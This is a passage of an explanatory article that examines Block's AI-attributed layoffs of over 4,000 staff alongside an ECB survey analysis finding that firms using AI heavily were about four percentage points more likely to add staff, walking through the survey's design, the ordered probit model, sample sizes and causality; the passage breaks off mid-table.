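# The European Central Bank survey finding that AI-using firms hire more, and its use against Block's explanation for its layoffs

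## What did Block announce, and what did the European Central Bank publish a week later?

On 26 February 2026 the American payments company Block announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its more than 10,000 jobs. Its head, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cuts to artificial intelligence (AI), saying that a much smaller staff could run the company with the new tools. Six days later, on 4 March, two economists at the European Central Bank (ECB), the central bank of the countries that use the euro, published an analysis of a survey of firms. Firms that used AI heavily were slightly more likely than others to be adding staff. Within days journalists were citing this finding against Block's explanation. Much of the argument is about what each can be evidence for, since Block was explaining its own decision and the ECB analysis was a statistical comparison of some 5,000 firms on another continent.

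### Block and its cuts

Block's main business is moving money. It began in 2009 with Square, which lets small businesses take card payments, and later added Cash App, a phone app that Americans use to send, spend, save and borrow money. According to Block's *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, more than 4.5 million sellers used Square in 2025, and Cash App had 59 million monthly active accounts. The company also holds a majority stake in the music streaming service TIDAL and sells bitcoin hardware. Block does some business in the euro area, where companies in Ireland, France and Spain use Square, but most of its staff worked in the United States. At the end of 2025, 2,472 of its 10,205 full-time employees worked elsewhere.

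Dorsey, who also co-founded Twitter, announced the cut in a letter to shareholders and in a note to staff that he posted on X. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* he wrote that the company would go from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He called this "nearly half", but the annual report's "more than 40%" is more accurate, since going from 10,205 to just under 6,000 is a cut of a little over 41%. Some of the 4,000 would leave at once, while others would enter consultation, the talks with employees that many countries require before a dismissal. Block expected to complete most of the cuts by the end of June. Tech Brew (2026) reported that some analysts called it the largest cut, as a share of a company's staff, in the history of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies.

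Dorsey wrote that Block was not in trouble, even though it was cutting two-fifths of its staff. Its gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what it sells, was 24% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. He attributed the cuts to AI, writing that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company". He said that a far smaller team at Block could already do more, and do it better, with tools the company was building itself. He predicted that within a year most companies would reach the same conclusion and make similar changes. He also wrote that he preferred one deep cut to a series of smaller ones.

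With the forecast, Dorsey went beyond explaining one company's restructuring and made a claim about work in general. He offered little evidence to test it. In explaining the layoffs, he gave no figures for the tasks AI had taken over at Block or the hours it had saved.

Block's shares rose on the news, but reports of how much differ because they measured the rise at different times. The shares stood at $54.53 on Thursday before the news, according to AP's *Fintech company Block lays off 4,000 of its 10,000 staff* (2026). They then reached nearly $69 in after-hours trading, a rise of about 26%, and were still up more than 20% before Friday's opening. The rise was 22% when Saini (2026) reported the news for Reuters on Thursday evening in *Jack Dorsey’s Block to cut over 4,000 jobs as AI use expands*. A figure of 24% also circulated, which is within the range of those evening trades. Block's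 quarterly gross profit also grew 24%, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

Block's shares had lost some of their gain by the end of the first full day of trading, closing on Friday up 16.8% (AP, *U.S. stocks sink and oil prices rise*, 2026) at $63.70 (Ballesteros, *Block Inc. (XYZ) Skyrockets 16.8% as Firm Lets Go of 4K Employees*, 2026). The S&P 500 fell 0.4% that day, so a rising market does not explain the jump.

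The jump in Block's share price is weak evidence about AI. Block announced the layoffs alongside quarterly results that beat its guidance and a higher forecast for 2026, and the jump doesn't show how much each contributed. Analysts told AP that investors bought the stock because of the promise of higher profit and efficiency. But a smaller payroll raises profit whether software has taken over the work or the company had more people than it needed.

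AP quoted Stephen Innes of SPI Asset Management, who called Block's announcement "a public case study" and contrasted the company with other large employers that had played down any link between AI and their job cuts. Fortune (2026) wrote that the move confirmed some of the fears of people who expect AI to destroy office jobs on a large scale. Others doubted Block's explanation from the start. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) appeared on 1 March. "AI-washing" means presenting layoffs made for other reasons as the result of AI.

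### The post from the ECB

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the ECB's blog, Laura Lebastard and David Sondermann (2026) asked whether firms in Europe had already started to replace people with AI. Lebastard is an economist at the bank and Sondermann a deputy head of division, and the views in the post are their own, not necessarily the ECB's. They used euro area firms' 2025 answers to the Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises (SAFE), a quarterly survey by the ECB and the European Commission, to compare firms that use or invest in AI with firms that do not. Users as a whole did not differ significantly from non-users in creating or shedding jobs, but firms making significant use of AI were "about 4% more likely" to take on staff. They concluded that investment in AI and intensive use of it were "not yet replacing jobs", but they expected AI to change production a good deal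 more than it had so far and thought its longer-term effect on employment less clear. As background they mentioned reports of thousands of job cuts at American companies, and named Amazon and Target. They did not mention Block, and the answers they analysed predate Dorsey's letter.

### How AI can shrink or enlarge a firm's workforce

AI gives firms economic reasons both to cut staff and to hire. Whether a firm's headcount falls or rises depends on which reasons are stronger.

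AI can reduce the number of workers a firm needs by doing some of the tasks that make up a job. Someone in customer support, for example, reads a complaint, looks up the account, decides what to offer and writes a reply. If AI looks up the account and drafts the reply, the job still exists, but each person gets through more complaints in a day. The firm can then handle the same number of complaints with fewer people, which is the mechanism Dorsey described.

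One upward push comes from sales. Take an invented firm with 100 employees, each of whom produces 10 units a month, so that the firm makes 1,000. AI raises output to 12.5 units per person. The firm could now make its 1,000 units with 80 people. But each unit also takes a fifth less labour, so the firm can charge less, and a lower price may bring in customers. If sales grow to 1,250 units, the firm needs all 100 employees again. If they grow to 1,500, it needs 120. The arithmetic behind this is

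headcount = output ÷ output per worker,

and it follows that a firm's workforce grows only if its output grows faster than its output per worker.

How much sales grow depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. Suppose wages are the invented firm's only cost and it passes on the whole saving by cutting its price by 20%. Sales must then rise by 25% to keep everyone employed. Demand can easily grow that much if the price has been holding buyers back, but not if they already buy all they want. AI may also raise sales without a price cut if it helps a firm develop better products.

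AI also pushes employment up by creating work. Firms need people to choose the tools, connect them to the firm's data, check what they produce and teach colleagues to use them. Lebastard and Sondermann thought this probably explained part of their result, since firms may be hiring people to bring in AI while existing production continues as before. If so, some of the extra staff may reflect this overlap, and a firm might need fewer people once the old way of working ends.

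In the European Central Bank survey, the growth in employment came from firms that used AI for research and development and for innovation. Firms that used it to reduce labour costs hired less and laid off more, but only 15% of AI-using firms gave labour costs as a reason, too few to outweigh the rest. The result is therefore consistent with a company behaving as Dorsey said Block was, but it suggests that such companies were not typical of the euro area in 2025.

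To meet its forecast with a smaller workforce, Block would have to roughly double its gross profit per employee. In 2025 it made $10.36 billion in gross profit with about 10,200 employees, or roughly $1 million each. For 2026 it forecast $12.2 billion, 18% more, which comes to about $2 million each for just under 6,000 people. (The true ratio for 2026 will be lower, since many of those leaving were still on the payroll for part of the year.) At $2 million per employee, the forecast growth was far too small to keep the workforce at its old size. These figures don't show how much of the increase per employee would come from AI.

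### Hires, layoffs and headcount

People on both sides of the argument use "hiring" and "firing" loosely, which can hide a difference in what the numbers measure. A firm that hires 10 people and loses 6 has grown by 4, while a firm that hires 30 and loses 30 has done three times as much hiring without growing. A firm can also shrink without laying anyone off, by leaving posts empty when people resign or retire.

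Lebastard and Sondermann also write of hiring and firing, but their calculation uses the net change, meaning whether a firm's workforce grew, stayed the same or shrank during the quarter. A firm that dismissed 20 clerks and recruited 25 engineers would count as having grown, so the survey result would not reveal the layoffs, even if AI had taken over the clerks' tasks. Block announced both the number of departures, over 4,000, and the remaining headcount, just under 6,000. Any later hiring would raise the headcount without changing the number of layoffs.

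Similarly, employment can rise at one firm while it falls across the whole economy. For example, two accountancy firms might have 50 employees each. One adopts AI, lowers its fees, wins clients from the other and grows to 60 employees. The other loses business and falls to 35. Anyone comparing the two would correctly find that the firm with AI added staff and the firm without it cut them, even though AI reduced the total number of jobs from 100 to 95.

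Overall employment can also rise despite a large layoff at one firm. People who lose their jobs at Block may find work at other companies, including new ones, and customers who pay less for one service have more to spend on something else. Neither a layoff at one firm nor growth at AI-using firms therefore shows how AI affects total employment. Measuring that effect requires following workers and competitors as well as the firms that adopt AI.

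The public argument mostly ignored these distinctions. If Dorsey was right, Block was an early example of what AI does once a company reorganises around it, and most other companies would follow within a year. Tom's Hardware's *AI creates jobs, data from bank survey shows* (2026) set the ECB post against that account, on the ground that the firms using AI most were, if anything, adding people. In this argument, either Block showed what AI does to jobs and the European firms had not got that far, or the European firms showed it and Block was an exception or had cut staff for other reasons.

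## Which firms did the survey ask, and what did it ask them?

The finding that journalists set against Block's explanation comes from SAFE, a survey mainly about whether firms, especially small ones, can get the finance they need. It began in 2009, ran twice a year at first and has been quarterly since 2024. According to the ECB's *Data and methodological information*, the results help the bank make its decisions. The interview also covers turnover, profits, investment and the number of employees. In June and December 2025 the ECB added questions on AI.

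### The firms and the people who answered for them

For the December round, interviewers questioned 5,067 firms between 19 November and 15 December 2025. They covered 12 of the 20 countries that then used the euro: the four largest economies (Germany, France, Italy and Spain), along with the Netherlands, Belgium, Austria, Ireland, Portugal, Greece, Finland and Slovakia. The eight smaller countries they left out have less than 3% of the euro area's employees.

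The ECB's guide to the survey's methods, *Survey on the access to finance of enterprises* (2025), explains that the firms come from Orbis, a business register, with a target number for each country, size and sector. Most interviews take place by telephone (86% in the same round a year earlier) and the rest online. A senior executive, such as a general manager, finance director or chief accountant, answers for the firm. This means one person, often from the finance side, judges how much the whole firm uses AI, and may not know how often colleagues use a chatbot.

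SAFE surveys only for-profit firms with at least one employee besides the owner. It leaves out farming, public administration, education and health care. It also leaves out financial services, which matters for any comparison with Block.

The ECB weights the answers so that each combination of firm size, sector and country counts in proportion to its share of employment. It does this because firms with fewer than ten employees make up 92% of all firms in the euro area but have only 31% of the jobs, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.2% of firms and have 30% of the jobs. A published "percentage of firms" is therefore closer to the percentage of jobs at such firms than to the percentage of businesses.

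### The questions on AI

*Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, gives the wording of both sets of questions. In June 2025 interviewers asked whether a firm had ever invested in AI or was currently doing so, and what share of its total investment over the past 12 months had gone to AI. The interviewers gave data analysis, customer service and process automation as common uses. In the June results, published in the ECB's *Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises in the euro area* for the second quarter of 2025, 34% of firms had invested in AI, and AI accounted for 5.6% of investment on average.

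In December, the survey asked about firms' use of AI. Interviewers first explained that AI included predictive tools such as machine learning and image recognition, generative tools such as chatbots, and robotic process automation, which is software that carries out routine office steps. They then asked: "How would you assess the use of AI technologies in your firm?" Firms could answer that they did not currently use it, used it very infrequently or experimentally, or that their use was moderate or significant. *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don't?* (Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia, 2026) calls use "intensive" if the firm answered "significant".

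Firms that used AI then picked their two main reasons from a list of five. Firms that did not use it, or did not use it significantly, gave two reasons for not using it more. Finally, every firm estimated how much of its investment over the next 12 months would go to AI.

In the middle of this sequence, the ECB ran an experiment that affected the answers on planned investment. Interviewers told a random half of the firms how many similar firms had already invested in AI. Ferrando and colleagues report that firms given this information planned to put nearly two percentage points more of their investment into AI. The average across all surveyed firms was 9%, which is probably about a percentage point higher than it would have been without the experiment, since only half the firms heard the information. The experiment could not have influenced the answers on current use, because that question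 came earlier.

### How much firms used AI

About 70% of firms used AI, but few used it much. In the ECB's *Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises in the euro area* for the fourth quarter of 2025, 33% reported very infrequent or experimental use, 31% moderate use and 7% significant use. Another 27% did not use AI, and nearly all the rest did not know. The table also shows the shares Ferrando and colleagues found for different kinds of firm.

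| Firms | Do not use AI | Use AI significantly |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 27% | 7% |
| Fewer than 10 employees | 41% | 7–8% |
| 10 to 49 employees | 35% | 7–8% |
| 50 to 249 employees | 25% | 7–8% |
| 250 or more employees | 13% | 7–8% |
| Up to five years old | about 25% | 15% |
| Construction | 34% | 4% |
| Information technology, communications and research | 9% | 28% |

Large firms were much more likely than small ones to use AI at all, but no more likely to use it significantly. Among firms that use AI, small ones are therefore more likely to use it significantly, as Chaloupka and colleagues also found.

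The differences between sectors were much wider. Significant use was seven times as common in information technology, communications and research as in construction. Some firms in the first group develop or sell AI tools, so part of their growth may come from other companies' spending on AI.

The figure for young firms is less reliable than the others. Young firms make up 3% of the sample, or about 150 firms, so the 15% that reported significant use are probably a couple of dozen firms. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that firms founded around or after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 could build AI into their work from the start.

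AI use also varied by country. In the Netherlands, 85% of firms used AI and 23% used it significantly. Belgium had the next highest share of significant users, at 18%. Italy had the lowest overall use, at 52%. Overall use in France was close to the euro area average, but only 22% of French firms reported moderate or significant use, compared with 47% of German firms.

### How many firms lie behind the finding

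Lebastard and Sondermann first wrote that 3,500 firms had taken part, then corrected this to 5,000 on the afternoon of publication day, which fits the 5,067 firms in the December round. But they also gave "around 5,300" as the number of firms in their statistical comparisons, which is more than the December round contained and closer to the 5,367 firms that answered in June. They did not explain how they combined the two rounds. Only the December interviews included the question on AI use, so at most 5,067 firms can have answered it.

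Far fewer of them were heavy users. Ferrando and colleagues count 3,268 firms that used AI, of which 2,914 used it less than significantly. That leaves

3,268 − 2,914 = 354 significant users.

The finding that heavy users of AI were more likely to be adding staff therefore depends on about 350 firms, in 12 countries and in sectors from construction to software. The sample had 383 firms with at least 250 employees, and if 7–8% of those were heavy users, only about 30 of the 350 were that large. Any result for large, heavy users would be very uncertain.

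The same counts help to explain why Lebastard and Sondermann wrote that "two-thirds" of firms used AI while their colleagues at the ECB reported 70%. Lebastard and Sondermann left out firms that did not respond. Ferrando and colleagues' figures imply that 99 firms answered "don't know", and without them the 3,268 users are 66% of the sample. That share is unweighted, whereas the 70% is weighted towards large firms, which use AI more often.

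A rough calculation supports this explanation. In the plain count, 34% of firms did not use AI. Multiplying the rate of non-use in each size class by that class's share of jobs, from the smallest firms to the largest, gives

(0.31 × 41%) + (0.22 × 35%) + (0.16 × 25%) + (0.30 × 13%) ≈ 28%,

which is close to the published 27%. Lebastard and Sondermann also wrote that a quarter of firms invested in AI, while the ECB's report on the June round gives 34%. Weighting probably explains that gap too, since large firms were more likely to invest. It makes no difference to the 7% of firms with significant use, because that share hardly varies with size.

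### Why firms used AI, and what the 15% counts

Ferrando and colleagues give these shares for the five reasons:

- improving core processes: 33%
- improving supporting processes, such as administration: 28%
- reducing personnel costs: 15%
- supporting research, development and innovation: 13%
- expanding the range of products or services: 10%

Lebastard and Sondermann treated the 15% as a share of firms when they argued that there were too few cost-cutting firms to offset the hiring elsewhere. But the 15% is almost certainly a share of answers, and the share of firms is about twice as high.

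The European Commission and ECB's questionnaire, *Survey on the access to finance of enterprises, 2025 Q4*, required exactly two reasons from each firm that could give any. If the ECB had published the percentage of firms naming each reason, the five figures would therefore add up to about 200%. They add up to 99%, or to exactly 100% in the ECB's fourth-quarter report, which lists 29% for supporting processes, so they are percentages of answers. If 100 firms give 200 answers and 15% of those are "reduce personnel costs", that makes 30 answers from 30 different firms. About 30% of AI-using firms therefore named personnel costs as one of their two main reasons.

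The ECB's descriptions leave this unclear. The notes to its chart refer to a "weighted share of firms", while the text beside it describes the two most common reasons as "accounting for 33% and 29% of usage". The estimate of 30% would be too high if the ECB had kept only one reason per firm, but neither its report nor the later paper mentions this. Firms that could not name a reason might also lower the estimate slightly.

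Doubling the share does not overturn the main result, because Lebastard and Sondermann compared what firms reported about their workforces and did not use the 15% figure. It does weaken their explanation for the positive overall result, because firms using AI to save on staff were not a small fringe. In wholesale and retail trade, cutting personnel costs made up 21% of the answers, which implies that about four in ten AI-using firms there had this aim. In information technology, communications and research, the share of answers was 9%, or nearly two firms in ten. Large and medium-sized firms also gave this reason more often than the smallest ones.

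The answers record what managers hoped to achieve with AI, and the same project could fit under more than one heading. A firm that wants to reduce personnel costs might save on overtime without cutting jobs, and a firm that chose "improve non-core area processes" might end up needing fewer administrators.

ECB economists also disagree about whether firms that use AI heavily have different aims. The ECB's fourth-quarter report found that firms gave similar reasons for using AI, however much they used it. Chaloupka and colleagues, using the same survey round, wrote that intensive users more often mentioned research and new products, while firms at an early stage of using AI more often mentioned costs and efficiency. They gave no percentages, so the difference may be small.

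### What the answers leave out

SAFE's question on jobs records only the direction of change since the start of October. If a manager offered a number, the script called for the interviewer to ask only whether employment had gone up or down. A firm of 10 people that added one and a firm of 1,000 that added 200 therefore gave the same answer. The period was also short, at seven weeks for a firm interviewed on 19 November and nearly eleven for one interviewed on 15 December.

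The survey asks for each firm's current headcount, and many firms take part more than once. Researchers could therefore calculate how much some of them grew or shrank, but Lebastard and Sondermann used only the direction of change.

No question covers the occupation, pay or skills of the people who joined or left. Lebastard and Sondermann said they could not tell what kind of workers the firms had hired. They inferred that many were probably highly skilled, because the growth came from firms using AI for research and innovation. SAFE also does not count freelancers as employees. If a publisher stopped paying freelance translators because a chatbot could do the work, it would report its number of employees as unchanged.

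The questionnaire defines AI broadly but does not define the levels of use, whether by hours, number of staff or share of tasks, so each manager decided what "significant" meant. A design studio where everyone uses a chatbot every day could choose the same answer as a wholesaler that runs its whole stock system on machine learning. A manager who compares the firm with less advanced rivals might choose "significant" where another manager would choose "moderate".

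A firm's answer still has some connection with what it does. Chaloupka and colleagues found that more than 84% of firms that chose the top answer, significant use, had invested in AI, compared with 33% of those one step below, the moderate users. Significant users also planned to put about 20% of their investment over the following year into AI, while moderate users planned 11%. Spending does not measure, however, how much of a firm's work was done with AI.

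## What does "about 4% more likely to take on staff" mean?

The 4% most likely means four percentage points. If 20 of every 100 comparable firms added staff over the quarter, about 24 of every 100 firms making significant use of AI did. Lebastard and Sondermann did not put it this way, nor did they say which firms they compared the heavy users with. News reports described the comparison group in different ways.

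### From the answers to the figure

The firms' answers about their workforces (fallen, stayed the same or risen) have an order but no measurable distance between them. Lebastard and Sondermann therefore used an ordered probit, a statistical model for outcomes that come in ranked categories. It treats every firm as having a hidden score for how strongly its circumstances push it towards growth:

score = z + b × A + ε

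The variable A is 1 if the firm makes significant use of AI and 0 if not, so b is how much significant use adds to the score. The term z combines the firm's other recorded characteristics, such as its size and whether its sales are rising. The term ε covers everything the economists could not observe, which they assume is a random draw from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

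Two cut-off points, c₁ and c₂, connect the score to the answers. The workforce falls if the score is below c₁, stays the same if it is between c₁ and c₂, and rises if it is above c₂. Gould (1999) discusses cut-off points with another three-outcome example in *Interpreting the cut points in ordered probit and logit*. Software estimates b, the cut-off points and the weights inside z together, choosing the values that make the firms' actual answers most probable.

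With Φ(x) as the share of the bell curve that lies below x, the three probabilities are

P(fell) = Φ(c₁ − z − bA)

P(same) = Φ(c₂ − z − bA) − Φ(c₁ − z − bA)

P(rose) = 1 − Φ(c₂ − z − bA).

The marginal effect of significant use on "rose" is the change in the last probability when A goes from 0 to 1 and z stays as it was:

marginal effect = Φ(c₂ − z) − Φ(c₂ − z − b).

Suppose that, among firms without significant use, 15% shrink, 65% stay the same and 20% grow. On a bell curve, 80% of the area lies below 0.842 and 15% below −1.036, so c₂ − z is 0.842 and c₁ − z is −1.036. If b is 0.135, the chance of growth becomes 1 − Φ(0.707), or 24%, and the chance of shrinking becomes Φ(−1.171), or about 12%.

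| Invented example | Fell | Stayed the same | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without significant use of AI | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| With significant use of AI | 12% | 64% | 24% |

The marginal effect on "rose" is 24% − 20%, or four percentage points.

The effect of the same b depends on a firm's initial chance of growing. It would add 2.6 percentage points for a firm with a 10% chance and 5.4 for one with a 50% chance. A single published figure therefore has to summarise effects that vary between firms. Lebastard and Sondermann do not specify whether theirs is the average effect over all firms or the effect for one average firm.

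### What the economists held fixed

Heavy users of AI differ from other firms in many ways that affect hiring. They are more often young, for instance, and more often in software. Lebastard and Sondermann tried to remove such differences by putting these control variables into z:

- the number of employees
- the changes in turnover, profitability and investment during the quarter
- the change in the firm's economic outlook during the quarter
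- the investment the firm expected to make over the next year
- its country, sector and age group

For the last line they used fixed effects, which give each country, sector and age group its own constant in the score. A Dutch software firm's z therefore includes the Dutch constant and the software constant, whether or not the firm uses AI.

Ideally, the calculation would compare two Dutch software firms of the same age and size, with the same recent sales, profits and plans, where only one used AI heavily. With about 350 heavy users across 12 countries, few such pairs can exist. The model therefore assumes that each characteristic adds the same amount to the score of every firm that has it, so being Dutch, for example, counts as much in construction as in software.

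The size of the result depends heavily on the choice of controls. Ferrando and colleagues controlled only for firm size, sector and location, and found a gap of 21 percentage points between significant users and non-users in the same survey round.

### Percent or percentage points?

Read literally, "4% more likely" is a relative increase, which would raise a 20% chance of taking on staff to 20.8%. An increase of four percentage points would raise it to 24%. The gap between the two readings depends on the share of firms that would add staff anyway.

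| Share of comparable firms adding staff | Four percentage points more | 4% more in relative terms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 24% | 20.8% |
| 30% | 34% | 31.2% |

The chart that accompanies the result suggests that "4%" means 4 percentage points. Its vertical axis is labelled "percentage marginal probability of an increase in the workforce", and its notes describe the bars as marginal effects from the ordered probit. A marginal effect is one probability minus another, so it is measured in percentage points. To get a relative increase, Lebastard and Sondermann would have had to divide that difference by the comparison firms' probability of increasing their workforce, and they don't mention doing this.

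ECB economists have also used the percent sign loosely elsewhere. In *Adopting and investing in AI*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues (2026) wrote that significant users were more likely than non-users to expect higher turnover and more investment, "by 21% and 13%, respectively". These figures were coefficients from regressions with a yes-or-no outcome, which are normally differences in percentage points. In July, the same economists published estimates for both outcomes with added controls, giving them as 17 and 9 percentage points. Chaloupka and colleagues also report the marginal effects from their analysis of the survey in percentage points.

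The size of the sample points the same way. Four percentage points of 354 significant users is about 14 firms, while a relative 4% on a base of 20% would be about three firms. If a fifth of such firms normally grow, chance alone would typically move the share in a sample of that size by about two percentage points up or down:

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 354) ≈ 0.021.

A gap of 0.8 points would be too small to distinguish from that noise, yet Lebastard and Sondermann contrasted the result with the lack of a significant difference among AI users in general. A gap of four points is about twice the typical fluctuation, which is roughly where economists begin to regard a difference as more than luck. This check is crude because it leaves out the controls and the uncertainty about the comparison firms, but it suggests that the true gap could easily be two points or six. Neither the post's text nor the chart's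 notes give a margin of error.

The 20% in these examples is invented. The ECB tracks the share of firms reporting more employees, but the text of its report on the December round does not give that share. Ferrando and colleagues give only net percentages, the share of firms that grew minus the share that shrank. Their figures imply that growing firms outnumbered shrinking ones by about four in every hundred firms, after weighting by how common each level of AI use was. The invented example, with 20% growing and 15% shrinking, is close to that, but so is a quarter in which 30% grew and 26% shrank. The relative size of the effect is therefore unknown, because adding four percentage points would increase a 20% share by a fifth but a 30% share by only about an eighth.

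### Compared with which firms?

Lebastard and Sondermann wrote that significant users of AI were about 4% more likely to take on staff, but did not say which firms they were comparing them with. Journalists supplied three different groups. The Brussels Times' *AI not replacing EU workers on a massive scale yet, says ECB* compared them with occasional users, Digital Watch's *ECB reports minor impact of AI on employment* with the average, and The Daily Perspective's *AI Investment Linked to Job Growth, Not Layoffs, European Data Shows* (2026) with non-adopters. The Daily Perspective also attributed the 4% to heavy investment in AI, but the figure is for heavy use.

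The post gives some support to more than one of these versions. Lebastard and Sondermann first say they compare firms that use AI with firms that do not, which suggests that the comparison group is non-users. But just before giving the 4% figure, they say they separate firms that use AI frequently from those that use it rarely, which is probably the source of the version that mentions occasional users.

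The comparison group is not identified in the notes to the chart, but it is unlikely to have been lighter users alone. According to the notes, the dataset covered around 5,300 firms, far more than the 3,268 that used AI in December, so it must have included non-users. That leaves two likely designs. The economists may have given each level of use its own term in the model, with non-users as the baseline, as Ferrando and colleagues did in their regressions. Or they may have used a single yes-or-no variable for significant use, which would make the baseline every other firm, from non-users to moderate users.

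Fortunately, the choice makes little difference to the figure. Users as a whole were about as likely to grow as non-users, and only 11% of users were significant users. If the significant users were four points above non-users and users as a whole were exactly level with them, the lighter users must have been about half a point below:

(0.11 × 4) + (0.89 × −0.5) ≈ 0.

The gap would then be 4.0 points against non-users, about 4.3 against all other firms and 4.5 against lighter users. Users as a whole could also have been slightly above non-users without the difference being statistically significant. If they were one point above, the gap between significant and lighter users would shrink to about 3.4 points. All of these figures are near four, and the sampling error is larger than the differences between them.

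### The other results on current hiring

The 4% is one of several results that Lebastard and Sondermann reported about firms' current workforces.

| Firms | Result for the current workforce |
|---|---|
| All firms using AI, against non-users | No significant difference |
| Firms making significant use of AI | About 4 points more likely to have grown |
| Firms investing in AI, against firms not investing | Nearly 2 points more likely to have grown |
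| Small firms | Drove the positive effect |
| Large firms | Neutral |
| Firms using AI for research and innovation | More likely to have grown |
| Firms using AI to cut labour costs | Less likely to have grown, more likely to have shrunk |

The first row uses "significant" in the statistical sense, so any difference there was small enough to be due to chance. That does not show that AI had no effect on these firms' workforces. The model has only one b for each AI variable, and it moves all firms' scores in the same direction. As the lecture slides *Ordered Choice Models* explain, a positive coefficient always makes the top category more likely and the bottom one less likely, and only the categories in between can go either way. If AI made some firms grow and others shrink, the effects could cancel out. For example, if 30% of AI users grew and 25% shrank, compared with 20% and 15% of non-users,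 an ordered probit would estimate the effect of AI at almost exactly zero, even though many more of the users' workforces changed.

Something similar may explain the result for AI users as a whole, because the effects for innovation and for cost-cutting ran in opposite directions. For the cost-cutting firms, Lebastard and Sondermann reported "negative effects on hiring and positive effects on layoffs". In this model those are the same finding, since a negative b both lowers the chance of growth and raises the chance of shrinking. The firms' answers were also about net changes in staff, which don't show whether anyone was laid off.

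The text of the post gives no numbers for either reason. It is also unclear whether the comparison firms in these two calculations were only AI users with other motives or included non-users. The two groups can overlap, since each firm named two main reasons and a firm that named both innovation and personnel costs would count in both.

For investment, Lebastard and Sondermann did name the comparison. Firms that invested in AI were nearly 2% more likely to take on staff than firms that did not. By the same reasoning as before, that means nearly two percentage points. The two results can't be added to get six points for a firm that both invests in AI and uses it heavily, because most significant users had also invested, so the two calculations partly cover the same firms.

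In the post, the result by firm size directly follows the passage on investment. The newspaper Cyprus Mail took the result to apply only to investment, but Lebastard and Sondermann write more broadly that "AI is neutral for large firms' employment". They do not define "small" or "large" in the post, though the ECB's usual threshold for large firms is 250 employees. They add in a footnote that the pattern matches a similar study by the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm.

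"Neutral" is best read as "no detectable effect". Only about 30 large firms were among the significant users, so chance alone would typically move the share of growing firms by about seven percentage points, and an effect of four points would be too small to detect. The test for investment is better, but still weak. Even if half of the 383 large firms in the December round had invested in AI, chance would typically move the gap between investors and non-investors by about four points, twice the effect found for firms in general.

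Lebastard and Sondermann's conclusion goes somewhat beyond these results. They accepted that AI may be costing jobs at certain companies, but wrote that "the average firm is more likely to take on additional staff" to work with the technology and invest in it. That fits the quarter of firms that invested in AI and the 7% that used it significantly, but the average user's chance of growing did not differ measurably from a non-user's.

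### A chance of growth and a number of jobs

None of these results measures how many jobs firms added or cut. A group of firms can be more likely to grow and still lose more jobs than it gains. In an invented example, 100 firms do not use AI heavily. Twenty of them add two people each and 15 lose two each, for a gain of 10 jobs. Among 100 heavy users, 24 add two people each and 12 lose ten each, for a loss of 72 jobs. The heavy users are four percentage points more likely to have grown, and fewer of them shrank, yet they cut far more jobs. With different invented numbers, they could just as easily have added hundreds.

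The 4% also covers only one quarter. Multiplying it by four would not give a yearly figure, because a firm that grows in the spring may grow again in the autumn, or may shrink in between.

It is also unclear how much each firm counted in the calculation. Ferrando and colleagues state that they used the survey's weights in their regressions, but the notes on Lebastard and Sondermann's calculation do not mention any. If Lebastard and Sondermann used none, a bakery with five employees influenced the result as much as a manufacturer with 5,000, and 92% of the firms in the December round had fewer than 250 employees. The 4% would then describe the typical heavy user, which is a small company, and could differ a good deal from what happened to the typical employee of a heavy user.

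## Does using AI lead firms to hire, or do growing firms use more AI?

AI may lead firms to hire, or firms that are growing anyway may be quicker to use AI. Either or both could explain why heavy users of AI hire more than other firms. Economists at the ECB have published two estimates of this hiring gap from the same survey, and one is about five times the other.

### 21 points or four

In March 2026, Lebastard and Sondermann put the gap at about four percentage points. In July, Ferrando and colleagues reported changes in firms' workforces and turnover over the previous three months as net percentages, meaning the share of firms reporting an increase minus the share reporting a decrease.

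| Use of AI | Workforce | Turnover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2% |
| Very infrequent | 5% | 7–8% |
| Moderate | 2% | 7–8% |
| Significant | 25% | 13% |

Nearly all of the difference in the workforce figures is between significant users of AI and everyone else, and moderate users did slightly worse than infrequent ones. If hiring increased steadily as a result of greater AI use, moderate users should come second. AI might affect staffing only once a firm has rebuilt its work around it. But the firms that answered "significant" may also differ in other ways, and managers of fast-growing companies may be more willing to describe their technology in strong terms.

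After controlling for firm size, sector and location, significant users were still 21 percentage points more likely than non-users to have added staff. That is much larger than the four points in the March post, and the sampling error on either figure is probably only a few points, so chance cannot explain the difference.

An obvious explanation is that Lebastard and Sondermann held more things fixed: turnover, profitability, investment, the firm's outlook and its age. On this reading, most of the 21 points arose because heavy users were doing well, and firms that do well hire. A rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the answer. A control can reduce the gap only if heavy users differ from other firms on it and if it goes along with hiring. Suppose that firms with rising turnover were 30 percentage points more likely to add staff than firms with flat turnover. Heavy users were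 11 points ahead of non-users on turnover, so turnover would account for

0.11 × 30 ≈ 3 percentage points

of the gap in hiring. The other controls would remove more, but they overlap, because a firm with rising sales usually has rising profits and a better outlook too. It is hard to get from 21 points to four in this way, so some of the fall probably comes from differences in method.

Weighting is one such difference. Ferrando and colleagues weighted their regressions by employment, which gave the 30 or so large firms among the heavy users roughly 30% of that group's weight. If ten more of those firms had added staff, the weighted share of heavy users that were growing would have risen by about ten points, compared with three in an unweighted count. Lebastard and Sondermann may have used no weights, and their model, set of firms and perhaps comparison group were also different. Neither team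 published a version that adds the controls one at a time, which would show how much each matters.

### Whether to hold sales fixed

Even a full explanation of the fall would not show which estimate is closer to the effect of AI, because higher sales can either lead firms to use AI or result from it. The invented figures below fit both cases.

| | Sales rose | Sales did not rise | Total adding staff |
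|---|---|---|---|
| 100 heavy users of AI | 60 firms, of which 24 added staff | 40 firms, of which 4 added staff | 28 |
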